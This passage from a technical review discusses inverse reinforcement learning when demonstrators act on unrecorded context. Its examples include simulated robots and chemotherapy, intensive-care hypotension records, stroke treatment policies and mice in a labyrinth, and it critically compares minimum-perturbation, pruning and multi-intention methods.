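Two other tasks add a second choice. After the first turn, the robot reaches a portal that moves it to a landing area near the top of the room, where it has to choose left or right again. In the dependent version, one bit determines both choices, so the expert goes left twice or right twice. In the independent version, each choice has its own bit and all four combinations occur. The researchers generated 500 expert trajectories for each task. The table gives accuracy inside the decision regions, which here are the areas where the robot has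 to choose.

| Task | Hidden bits | Conventional IRL | Minimum-perturbation IRL | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1 | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two dependent choices | 1 | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two independent choices | 2 | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |

Outside the decision regions, conventional IRL was already right at least 99.6% of the time. Inside them it did somewhat better than chance (50%), probably because a robot that has begun to turn is slightly off-centre, so its position indicates its direction.

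The learned perturbations were largest near the places where the robot had to choose which way to turn. They raised the reward for the correct turn and lowered it for the alternatives. In a two-dimensional plot of the $z_n$, the episodes formed two groups in the tasks with one hidden bit and four groups in the task with two. This is the right structure, but sorting the episodes by which way the robot turned would have produced the same groups.

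Benac and colleagues conclude that the perturbation size matches the amount of hidden information. The best evidence is the comparison between the two-choice tasks. Conventional IRL is almost equally inaccurate in both, so someone judging by its accuracy alone would conclude that the same amount of information is missing from both.

But the reward formula doesn't explain the difference in size. In an episode where the expert turns left twice, the room, the rewards and the places where it turns are the same in both tasks. If each kernel affects only nearby decisions, this episode needs the same two perturbations whether one bit or two determined the turns. The sizes should then be about equal, and roughly double the size for a single choice.

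Perhaps some kernels were wide enough to cover both places, so that one coefficient could favour left in each. Or perhaps the critic, which always receives all of $z_n$, learned to use a perturbation at the first choice as a signal at the second. Either way, the match between size and bits depends on implementation details, and the paper doesn't give the kernel width or the penalty weights.

The dependent task also shows that what counts as missing depends on what the policy is allowed to use. The second turn always repeats the first, so a policy with a memory could choose it correctly from the recorded positions alone. It would make 75% of the turns correctly in the dependent task and 50% in the independent one. The policies here use only the current position, so the perturbation must supply some information that the record already contains.

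The size of the perturbation also does not reflect how many points depend on the choice. The final turn is worth 100 points in the dependent task and 20 in the single-choice task, but the perturbations are almost the same size.

### Chemotherapy with part of the record hidden

The cancer simulator models 30 months of chemotherapy decisions for a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Its reward favours shrinking the tumour and penalises drug use. The researchers hid different parts of one set of 500 expert trajectories from the learner. Quiescent tissue, the part of the tumour that isn't growing, was the weakest predictor of treatment.

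| What the learner saw | Conventional IRL | Minimum-perturbation IRL | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except quiescent tissue | 93.73% | 97.68% | 0.54 |
| Month, quiescent tissue and damaged quiescent tissue | 91.72% | 97.17% | 0.91 |
| Month only | 87.87% | 96.26% | 1.65 |

The perturbation size triples as the record becomes less informative. Accuracy also falls slightly, so reaching 97.68% with only the month would presumably have taken an even larger perturbation. However, the second record includes quiescent tissue, which the first omits, so the three records don't simply get shorter.

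The method also indicates when the missing information matters. When only the month was recorded, conventional IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations fell near those months. When everything except quiescent tissue was recorded, the largest perturbations fell mostly near month 3. Someone studying real patients could use this to decide which case notes to read, although a plot of conventional IRL's accuracy by month would identify the same months.

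### Fitting each episode to its own actions

The rise from 67.9% to 99.6% shows a closer fit to known actions, not better prediction, because the algorithm is tested on the same actions it used to fit each $z_n$. The paper reports no accuracy on held-out episodes. When a new robot reaches the central area, its $z_n$ is still unknown, so the method has no advantage over conventional IRL. In the cancer simulator, the algorithm fits 20 coefficients per episode (ten kernels times two actions) to at most 30 yes-or-no decisions.

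A fairer test would fit $z_n$ to the first part of an episode and predict the rest. The first turn should be enough to predict the second in the dependent task, while predictions in the independent task should be no better than chance.

The method also can't distinguish missing context from arbitrary choice. Suppose both walls earned the same reward and the expert tossed a coin to choose between them. The positions and actions would look like those in the single-choice task, so the perturbation size would again be about 1.2, even though the record omits nothing that matters. The near-optimality assumption doesn't rule out this case, because the expert is optimal. The problem arises because the algorithm requires the actions to be predictable, which is a stronger condition than optimality.

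Differences in doctors' preferences cause a similar ambiguity. Benac and colleagues' method keeps one shared reward, which they contrast with methods that infer several experts or several rewards. But adding $z_n$ to the shared reward gives each episode its own reward, so neither the perturbation size nor the entropy floor can separate what doctors knew from what they wanted.

None of the simulated experiments includes a control that runs the method on a complete record, where the perturbation should be close to zero. Even the fullest cancer record omits quiescent tissue, so it's unclear how much of the 0.54 is due to that omission and how much the method would have produced anyway. Each experiment also used a single set of demonstrations and has no error bars, so the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 may well be noise.

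### A change in reward, not a count of bits

The size of the perturbation needed to account for two bits of missing information depends on which choices those bits determine. Suppose the temperature is 0.3, the shared reward makes all options equal, and the perturbation must make each recorded turn 99% likely. If the two bits determine two separate left-right choices, the total perturbation is $2\times0.3\ln 99\approx2.76$. If they determine one choice among four exits, it is $0.3\ln 297\approx1.71$.

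Because the shared reward is frozen, the result also may not be the true minimum. Suppose experts turn left in 90% of episodes. The first phase gives left an advantage of $0.3\ln 9\approx0.66$. To make each recorded turn 99% likely, the left-turning episodes then need a perturbation of 0.72 and the right-turning ones need 2.04, for an average of 0.85. If the shared reward favoured left by 1.38 instead, the left-turning episodes would need no perturbation and the right-turning ones would need 2.76, for an average of 0.28.

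The method freezes the shared reward so that the perturbations explain only what the recorded data can't. But the shared reward was itself learned from the incomplete record, so it gives weight to proxies such as the month in the cancer simulator. The perturbations can then be small even when the shared reward is badly wrong.

Distances between observations grow as more variables are recorded. At one unit from the centre in every variable, a kernel of width 1 has 61% of its full effect with one variable and 14% with four. A fuller record may therefore need larger coefficients to make the same correction. In the cancer simulator, the fullest record needed the smallest perturbation, so the greater distances can't explain the trend and may have made it look weaker. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that their kernels may be hard to fit with many variables.

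### How statisticians ask a similar question

Statisticians have long used sensitivity analysis to ask how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Benac and colleagues describe their work as similar in spirit.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, use a study of violence in Darfur as their example. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages held more pro-peace attitudes than others. But perhaps people who lived near the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different views to begin with. To see how much this kind of problem could matter, Cinelli and Hazlett calculate a robustness value,

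$$RV=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\Big),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{df}}},$$

where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the regression's degrees of freedom. In the Darfur study $t$ is 4.18 and df is 783, so the robustness value is 13.9%. A hidden variable that explained 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes would be just strong enough to eliminate the estimated effect. One that explained less of both would not be.

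They faced the same scaling problem as minimum-perturbation IRL. A hidden variable such as political attitudes has no natural unit, and doubling its scale halves its apparent effect on the outcome. Shares of variation don't depend on the scale, and they always lie between 0 and 1. The perturbation size has no such range, so it's hard to tell whether 1.65 is large.

Comparing a hidden variable with a recorded one can help show how much the hidden one might matter. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that gender was probably the strongest influence on who was attacked within a village, because the militia targeted women for sexual violence. Even a hidden variable three times as strong as gender would leave about 32% of the estimated effect. Minimum-perturbation IRL could use a similar benchmark by hiding one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the perturbation grows. The cancer experiments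 do something similar, but hide several variables at once.

Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, uses a measure that already includes this comparison. Her delta is how important the hidden variables would have to be, relative to the recorded ones, to eliminate an effect, so a delta of 2 means they would have to be twice as important. She suggests treating a result as robust if delta is above 1, partly because researchers usually try to record the most important variables first. To check this, she built a wage dataset with a known answer and hid different combinations of eight background variables. The hidden variables' actual importance relative to the recorded ones was between 0 and 1 in 86% of cases.

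Even this widely used measure can mislead. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, give an example where delta has to reach −32 to make an effect exactly zero, but a delta of only 0.586 can reverse its sign. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of hidden and recorded variables, and each leads to a different robustness check. Any single definition of perturbation size probably has the same problem.

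Sensitivity analysis also accounts for how the hidden variable affects the outcome, whereas minimum-perturbation IRL uses only actions. Under minimum-perturbation IRL, a variable that changed the expert's decisions without affecting the results would still count in full.

The two approaches also handle implausible answers differently. If only an implausibly strong hidden variable could overturn a finding, a statistician keeps the finding. By the same reasoning, if the doctors would look competent only with an implausible amount of missing context, the analyst should start to doubt the doctors. Minimum-perturbation IRL can't support that conclusion by itself, because it assumes that the doctors chose well.

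## Intensive-care records: missing context or poor decisions

The two-treatment example left a choice between trusting the doctors and trusting the record. Researchers have tried both approaches with data from the same hospital. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used IRL to find poor decisions. Two years later, Benac and colleagues used it to estimate how much context was missing from the record. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez co-wrote both papers.

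### What the hospital's database contains

The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a release with 73,181 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2019. According to *M3*, a paper about a tool for searching clinical data, the count has since grown to 94,458.

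The database has vital signs, laboratory results, prescriptions, infusions, procedures and whatever observations staff charted at the bedside. Its free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, so doctors' reasoning at the time of a decision is mostly absent. Some gaps are easy to overlook. For example, laboratories usually tell doctors the interim results of microbiology cultures, but the table of cultures has only the final interpretation. A doctor who started antibiotics because of an interim result would seem to have acted without a reason.

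Analysts then leave out more information when they choose which variables to give the algorithm, so a variable missing from its input may still be in the database.

### Trusting the clinicians

Benac and colleagues studied hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. They selected patients aged 18 to 80 who spent at least 24 hours in intensive care and whose mean arterial pressure fell to 65 mmHg or below. This gave 1,684 stays and about 100,000 hourly decisions. Each hour, the clinicians gave a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a fluid bolus through a drip, both, or neither.

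The researchers ran ordinary IRL and minimum-perturbation IRL on three versions of the record.

| What the algorithm saw | Ordinary IRL | Minimum-perturbation IRL | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The weak predictors barely changed the perturbation size. A measure of missing context should behave this way, because a column that has little to do with treatment shouldn't count as recovered context. But this is a fairly easy test, since the weak predictors changed ordinary IRL's accuracy just as little.

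With all 14 measurements, the perturbation size fell by 59%, so the vital signs and laboratory results must include much of what the clinicians responded to, or good proxies for it. The fit was also slightly looser, at 89.4% instead of 90.2%, which may account for a little of the drop. Ordinary IRL's training loss fell by only 19%, so the perturbation size doesn't just measure how unpredictable the treatments were.

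Benac and colleagues point out that even the full record may lack bedside assessments and other facts about the patient. These gaps might explain the remaining 5.63, but so might earlier treatments, which the database contains but the algorithm's input leaves out. A vasopressor often runs for hours, so knowing whether a patient is already on one should help to predict the next hour's treatment. Adding earlier treatments to the input might shrink the perturbation considerably, even though it would add no information from bedside assessments.

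Because the method assumes that the clinicians chose well, the 5.63 also includes the effects of any habits, preferences, mistakes or discrimination on their part. Race isn't among the 14 measurements, so if doctors treated Black and White patients differently for no medical reason, race would count as context that the record omits.

The 5.63 also can't be compared directly with the 0.54 from the cancer simulator, which had fewer possible treatments and shorter episodes. The method still fails to match about one treatment in ten. That is surprisingly many for a method that can adjust 120 coefficients in a stay with about 59 decisions, even with a penalty on the coefficients' size. Benac and colleagues consider it normal for noisy clinical data. They also note that the strongest earlier methods matched only 50% to 60% of treatments on this task. But their method has an obvious advantage because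 it adjusts the reward separately for every stay.

### Trusting the record

Bovenzi and colleagues have the opposite concern: clinicians differ in training and experience, so an algorithm that treats all their decisions as near-optimal may learn the wrong reward. They use a first round of IRL to identify poor decisions, remove the stays with the most of them, and run IRL again on the rest.

Their data cover 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted the patients' measurements into 200 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. IRL then gave each state a reward between −1 and 1. For every decision $t$, they calculated the expected reward of the next state under the treatment the clinician selected, $r_{sel}(t)$, and under the best available treatment, $r_{opt}(t)$. A stay with $n$ decisions gets the score

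$$C=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}e^{\,r_{sel}(t)-r_{opt}(t)}\Big)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(r_{sel}(t)-r_{opt}(t)\big)\Big).$$

The score is 1 if every choice was the best one. If the treatments fell short by 0.2 in half the hours, it is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. In the main analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the stays.

Pruning removes half of the stays however good the doctors are. In the two-treatment example, where the doctors made no mistakes, the first round of IRL infers that B is better. Pruning then removes every patient who got A and a third of those who got B. The second round uses only patients who got B, so it favours B even more strongly, and the data no longer contain any sign that A is ever right.

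Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first model could remove useful data. They suggest running the method from several random starting points, or removing fewer stays at a time. Neither would help with missing context, because the same variable would be missing in every run.

The researchers try to avoid blaming doctors for having sicker patients by comparing each treatment with the alternatives in the patient's recorded state, instead of judging it by the outcome. But this adjusts only for severity that the state captures. They make no adjustment for the rest, and two of their choices probably add to it. First, when a patient has no measurement of a variable yet, they fill in a normal value. If a doctor sees that a patient is gravely ill and acts before the first results arrive, the patient may look healthy in the data and the treatment excessive. Second, the state for sepsis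 has only five variables: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. It omits lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, although they used lactate for hypotension.

Pruning had a systematic effect. Among hypotension patients, average ALT, a liver enzyme that rises with liver damage, rose from 400 to 813 units per litre in the 25 lowest-reward states, so the second reward penalised severe illness more clearly. Removing a random half of the stays instead raised the level only from 308 to 326. Low-scoring stays also tended to end in states with lower rewards, but those rewards came from IRL too, so this isn't an independent check.

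A more independent check is whether the patients died in hospital, and Bovenzi and colleagues found no relationship between these deaths and pruning (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). One would expect more deaths among the pruned patients if their doctors had made serious mistakes, but also if these patients were sicker than they looked, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. As the researchers say, death is a crude measure of the quality of care.

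Pruning removed similar shares of most demographic groups, but a larger share of Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis. The remaining differences were in how far treatment fell short of the consensus, the best treatment under the second reward. For hypotension, the average shortfall was 0.0098 larger for Black than for White patients (p = 0.026), 0.0111 larger for Medicaid than for Medicare patients, and 0.0138 larger for single than for married patients. The gap between Black and White patients is about half a percent of the scale's range, which runs from −1 to 1. For sepsis, the shortfall did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's introduction reports the gaps for sepsis, but its results and discussion report them for hypotension.

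Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment, which they say suggests disparities in care. They are more cautious about insurance, saying that the age and disabilities of Medicare patients may explain the gap. The same caution should apply to race, because the gap could come from unequal care or from a medical difference between the groups that the 14 measurements don't capture.

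*Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct way to compare groups. The researchers would learn a treatment policy from one group, such as men with sepsis, apply it to the records of women, and measure how far its choices differ from the treatments the women received. So far they have reported only that a cloned policy predicts treatment fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and have left the group comparisons and IRL results to future work. Their plots suggest that women generally got less vasopressor than men, but the plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were. The planned comparison would adjust for 40 recorded features, but not for differences in illness that nobody recorded.

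### The same patient under both readings

Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 63. Of 100 patients with nearly identical measurements, 80 got fluid and 20, including this one, got a vasopressor. The doctor heard crackling in the patient's chest that suggested fluid in the lungs, and didn't want to add more. The algorithm's input doesn't include lung sounds.

Minimum-perturbation IRL would raise the reward for vasopressors in this stay. If fluid and vasopressors were the only options, the reward would have to rise by about 1.8 to make vasopressors 99% likely at the temperature Benac and colleagues used. This increase would correctly add to the estimate of missing context. The pruning method would probably rate fluid as the better treatment and lower the stay's score.

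Now suppose the patient's lungs were clear and the doctor gives everyone vasopressors out of habit. The data are the same, so both methods produce the same results as before. This time the pruning method correctly flags the decision as questionable, and the other method wrongly infers that context is missing.

A note the doctor wrote before giving the drug could settle the matter. A mention of crackling lungs would support the decision, while a mention of clear lungs would count against it. A discharge summary is weaker evidence because its author already knows how the patient fared. Notes may also help show what doctors are trying to achieve. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses them to learn treatment objectives, treating any reward function as an imperfect observation of the underlying goal.

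Richer recording would help in a similar way. If the hospital began to record lung sounds, and the patients with crackling lungs were the ones who got vasopressors, the apparent inconsistency would disappear. If vasopressors were equally common among patients with clear lungs, lung sounds wouldn't explain the choice, though some other variable still might. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives severity of symptoms, early warning signs and clinical intuition as examples of things that doctors use and records omit, though it's hard to see how a hospital could record intuition.

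Another option is to ask other doctors about the same patient. If they agree on a vasopressor after examining the patient, the first doctor probably had a good reason. If they disagree even with the same information, missing context can't be the whole explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive-care doctors examine six simulated sepsis patients, each with a mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a handover note. The doses of fluid and vasopressor varied widely "even when given the exact same information". In 40% of cases, the doctors wanted a senior colleague's opinion before they had seen any advice. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the variation, since doctors usually set a target and let the nurse adjust the dose.

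The context missing from a record can include advice the doctor received. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of 86 intensive-care doctors, seeing an AI recommendation shifted the fluid doctors prescribed by 90 ml per hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without it. A record of only the patient's condition would not explain the difference.

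Second opinions can also test whether unusual decisions are mistakes. For *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2013), a panel of experts reviewed 222 alerts about unusual decisions in the care of heart-surgery patients. They judged between 25% and 66% of the alerts to be correct, depending on the type of decision, with the highest rate for the most unusual ones. An unusual decision is therefore worth reviewing, but it is often appropriate. Reviewers who see only the electronic record, though, may lack the same bedside information that the algorithm lacks.

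Outcomes are hard to interpret, though they seem like the most natural evidence. Patients with fluid in their lungs may do worse whatever treatment they get, which would make vasopressors look harmful. Formal tests for doctors' errors need something closer to random assignment of patients to doctors.

### An apparent improvement on doctors

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded outcomes to search for a policy that does better than the doctors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how finding such a policy can misleadingly look like strong evidence that the doctors chose badly.

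Rhee analysed 44,894 of the 129,033 stroke patients in a Korean registry. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the algorithm chose among six drug strategies for preventing clots, some of which included a statin. Its reward depended mainly on a disability scale from 0 to 6, measured three months later, with each point worth 0.167.

The learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early deterioration, the advantage was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The E-value, a standard check, suggested that only a very strong hidden confounder could explain this result.

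Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information that predated treatment, and based the reward on the difference between the actual score $d$ and the predicted score $\hat d$:

$$r=-\frac{d-\hat d}{6}.$$

The reward is now 0.167 for a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends up at 3, and zero for a patient with a predicted score of 1 who ends up at 1, even though the second patient is less disabled. When Rhee adjusted both the final outcome and the deterioration penalty in this way, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), or 1.5% of a point on the disability scale. With one-year outcomes for 35,744 patients, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

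Rhee's explanation is that the original reward mostly measured how sick patients were at the start. Sicker patients got more intensive treatment and had worse outcomes, and the algorithm wrongly counted part of this pattern as an effect of treatment. The E-value did not reveal the problem because it applies to unrecorded confounders, and the registry had recorded severity.

But this can't be the full explanation. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment changes the average reward by the same amount under every policy, so it can't change the true difference between the learned policy and the doctors. If the estimated difference changes, something was wrong with the estimate. Missing context is one possible cause, because Rhee's prediction used 743 features and the policy's state had only 421. If doctors responded to some of the features outside the state, the algorithm would have evaluated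 their treatments incorrectly, and the subtraction would have removed some of that error.

The three-month comparison is also harder to interpret because the original reward included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a good recovery, and the adjusted reward dropped both. Part of the change may therefore come from the different goal. The one-year comparison is better evidence because neither version had these terms.

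The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's conservative estimate. Allowing for this raises one adjusted estimate from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still less than 3% of a point. Rhee notes that other studies have reported improvements of 10% to 32% over doctors. Three widely cited ones did not use the evaluation method that produced Rhee's figures, and on the stroke data a common shortcut gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large.

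None of this shows that the stroke doctors chose optimally. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already got the recommended anticoagulants, so there may have been little room for improvement. Rhee could adjust for severity because the registry had recorded it, but an analyst of the hypotension data couldn't adjust for lung sounds that nobody wrote down.

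## Mice whose motives change unseen

A better camera could record a driver's brake lights, and a hospital could start recording lung sounds, but sometimes the missing variable is inside the demonstrator. A thirsty mouse may turn a different way at a junction than one that has just drunk, and a film of their routes doesn't show why.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) presents an IRL method for this case. It uses one set of routes to infer several rewards and when the animal switched between them.

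### A labyrinth with one water port

Their main data come from an experiment by Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), reported in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Twenty mice each spent seven hours alone in the dark with free access to a labyrinth of 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, while an infrared camera filmed them from below. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only from a port in one of the dead ends. After each drop, the port gave nothing for 90 seconds. The other ten had water in their cages and got none from the port.

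Zhu and colleagues used 200 short routes from the first group and 207 from the second. Each route is a list of places and moves (left, right, reverse or stay). The list doesn't include the animal's thirst or tiredness, or whether the port was ready to give water.

As with the two treatments, a single reward can only be a compromise, here between heading for the port and heading home. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that sets out for a far corner but sometimes gives up and turns back. With one reward, their method learned a blend of the two policies.

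### A reward for each hidden intention

Their model gives the mouse a hidden intention $z_t$ at each step, which can take one of $K$ values. Each intention has its own reward and its own soft-optimal policy $\pi_z$. The intention can change from one step to the next, with a probability $\Lambda_{ij}$ of going from intention $i$ to intention $j$. The probability of a recorded series of moves is then a sum over every possible series of intentions:

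$$P(a_0,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{z_0,\dots,z_n}\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0\mid x_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid x_t),$$

where $\Pi$ gives the probabilities of the first intention and $x_t$ is the mouse's place.

The algorithm is another form of expectation-maximisation, the method that recovered the hidden grip in the ball-sorting experiment. It starts with arbitrary rewards and uses them to calculate how probable each intention was at each step. Suppose a thirsty mouse turns left at certain junctions 90% of the time and a tired one 20% of the time, and both intentions are equally likely at first. After one left turn, the probability that the mouse was thirsty is 82%. If intentions persist from one step to the next 95% of the time, a second left turn raises the probability to 94% at both steps. The estimate for the first step changes because the algorithm uses later moves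 as well as earlier ones.

Next, the algorithm randomly assigns each move to an intention according to these probabilities. It runs ordinary IRL separately on the moves assigned to each intention, re-estimates how often the intentions change, and repeats the process with the new rewards.

### How many intentions does a mouse have?

More intentions always allow a closer fit, and in the labyrinth each one adds 508 reward values, one for each combination of place and move. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model by its fit minus a penalty for extra parameters. Two intentions scored best for both groups of mice.

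For the mice without water at home, one recovered policy led them straight to the port, and the other led them back to the entrance and kept them there. Zhu and colleagues call these intentions "thirsty" and "tired". The probability of "thirsty" was high at the start of a route and then fell. The mice with water at home also had a "tired" intention, but their other intention, which Zhu and colleagues call "exploring", kept them wandering in the labyrinth.

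Modelling two intentions clearly improved predictions of held-out routes from the first group. The method also did better than an earlier one in which the reward drifts smoothly instead of switching. But the researchers ran the method from ten random starting points and kept the run that did best on the test routes, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

Two of the same researchers later published figures for longer routes from the same labyrinth. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, report an average log-probability per recorded move of −0.87 with one reward and −0.65 with three, which correspond to typical probabilities of 42% and 52%. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the neural network that estimates the intention receives the current move as an input. If the mouse always turned left under one intention and right under another,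 the network could use the turn to choose the matching intention, and the model would give each move a probability of 100% without predicting anything.

A method without this problem still showed a gain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used three rewards, and Sheng and colleagues put its score on these routes at −0.73, or 48% per move. Its rewards also depend on the mouse's previous location, so not all of the improvement comes from switching.

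Both later papers used three intentions, for water, home and exploration, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found two. Sheng and colleagues found that adding intentions kept improving the fit up to six, the most they tried, though by less each time. They chose three partly because they could say what each one meant. The number of intentions therefore depends on how the analyst divides the routes and how much detail is useful, so it isn't a count of the mouse's motives. Zhu and colleagues say that choosing the number lets researchers set the level of abstraction.

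The method may recover the rarer motive poorly even in simulation, where the true rewards are known. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that becomes more likely to give up each time it hits an obstacle. With two rewards, the average error in the recovered values was 2.40 for the main goal and 5.60 for giving up. With one reward, the errors were 2.06 and 6.74. The second reward reduced the error for giving up, but it was still more than twice as large as the error for the main goal.

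### Intentions that may be something else

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse chose correctly at least 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The information criterion was compatible with two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because that number was easier to interpret biologically.

| Intention | What the mouse did | Correct choices |
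|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stayed after a success and switched after a failure | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stayed after a success and chose at random after a failure | 64% |
| Exploration | Switched whatever had just happened | 56% |

These names suggest that the mouse wanted different things at different times. But the recorded state included only the last three choices and their results. If the mouse remembered more than that and used its memory to guess when the water would move, it would also seem to change its intention, even if it wanted water throughout. The hidden variable would then be what the mouse knew.

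The exploration mode that Ke and colleagues found in the labyrinth is a clearer example. In this mode, a mouse already at the port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. They explain this by the 90-second wait for the next drop, so their model represents a fact about the port as the mouse's preference for leaving.

### Three explanations for one set of choices

Suppose that on each visit a mouse comes to a junction where left leads to the port and right leads home. The log records only which way it turned, and half the turns are to the left. A hidden variable $z$ is 1 on half the visits and 0 on the rest. The reward for turning right is always 0, and the reward for turning left is

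$$r(z,\text{left})=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if } z=1,\\ -2 & \text{if } z=0.\end{cases}$$

At a temperature of 1, the mouse turns left 88% of the time when $z=1$ and 12% of the time when $z=0$. The overall rate is $0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.12=50\%$, as in the log.

This calculation doesn't depend on what $z$ means. It could be a fact about the world, such as whether the port is full (if the mouse can hear it refill), a bodily state such as thirst, or which of two kinds of mouse is being observed, one that likes the port or one that prefers home. The function $r(z,x,a)$ and the probability of every possible log are the same in all three cases, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish between them.

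The argument works for any reward function and any number of hidden values. One can always redescribe several agents with rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on as a single agent whose reward is $r_z$ in situation $z$, or redescribe that single agent as several. Zhu and colleagues describe related methods that sort whole episodes into groups and treat each group as a separate agent with its own reward.

Even in longer sequences, a mouse's foresight doesn't show whether the change is in its body or in its preferences. A mouse that knows it will soon be thirsty again has a reason to stay near the port, but a mouse that expected its tastes to change would plan ahead in the same way. Such foresight would count against Zhu and colleagues' model, in which each intention plans as though it will last forever.

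There may also be no hidden motive. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice didn't always take the same escape route. It suggests unmeasured variables as one possible reason, but also noise, imperfect learning, and the advantage of being hard for a predator to predict.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

The three explanations fit the same log but predict different results when someone intervenes or collects more data. The table shows how often mice would turn left under each one.

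| What $z$ stands for | If the port is always full | If every mouse drinks beforehand | If one mouse is followed over many visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the port is full | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Whether the mouse is thirsty | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Which kind of mouse it is | 50% | 50% | 88% or 12%, depending on the mouse |

The easiest test is to follow the same mouse, which requires only that the data identify each animal. In the labyrinth, the inferred intention often changed within a single route, so fixed differences between mice can't be the whole explanation. But a drink reduces the mouse's thirst and empties the port at the same time, so if the mouse then goes home, the route alone doesn't show which change it was responding to.

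To find out why the mice left, an experimenter could make the port refill at once. Mice that left because the port was empty should then stay for another drink, while mice that had drunk enough should still leave.

The original experiment compared thirsty mice that could get water from a port with less thirsty mice that had water at home and a port that never gave any. Zhu and colleagues attribute the second group's wandering to a lack of interest in water, but even a thirsty mouse would have had little reason to return to a dry port. Adding a group of thirsty mice with a dry port and a group with water at home and a working port would separate the effects of thirst and the port.

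Rosenberg and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a different question, whether mice remembered the way to the water or followed a scent they had left in the labyrinth. The mice's original routes were compatible with both explanations. The researchers then rotated the whole labyrinth 180 degrees, so that any scent trail would lead to the wrong dead end. Three of four mice still went to the real water port before visiting the wrong dead end, and the fourth made only one wrong visit first. Visits to the wrong dead end did rise by a factor of 1.8, so the scent or other marks had some effect.

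Another option is to measure the suspected variable directly. Ke and colleagues applied their method to recordings of mice in an empty arena, which included levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In two of the five modes they inferred, the rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48. The dopamine recordings are useful evidence because they don't come from the animals' choices, but the inferred rewards account for at most 23% of the variation in dopamine within those modes. For the labyrinth, a record of how much each mouse had drunk would be a more direct measure of thirst.

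### Asking people what they were doing

People can say what they were trying to do, although their answers may be incomplete or wrong. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, show how much a few intent labels can help. They used 66 demonstrations in which a person and a robot moved boxes to a truck. The hidden variable was the person's intent, such as which box to fetch next. They note that different models of hidden intent can produce the same frequencies of states and actions. With the intent labelled in 20% of the demonstrations, their method identified it correctly 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

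However, a method that did not account for intent did the task just as well, scoring −65.6 against −67.6 for the people. Intent mattered more in a simulated task where the experts could visit five landmarks in any order, so they often moved in opposite directions from the same place. The method without intent scored −10.9 on this task, while Seo and Unhelkar's method scored 27.9 without any labels and the experts scored 40.1.

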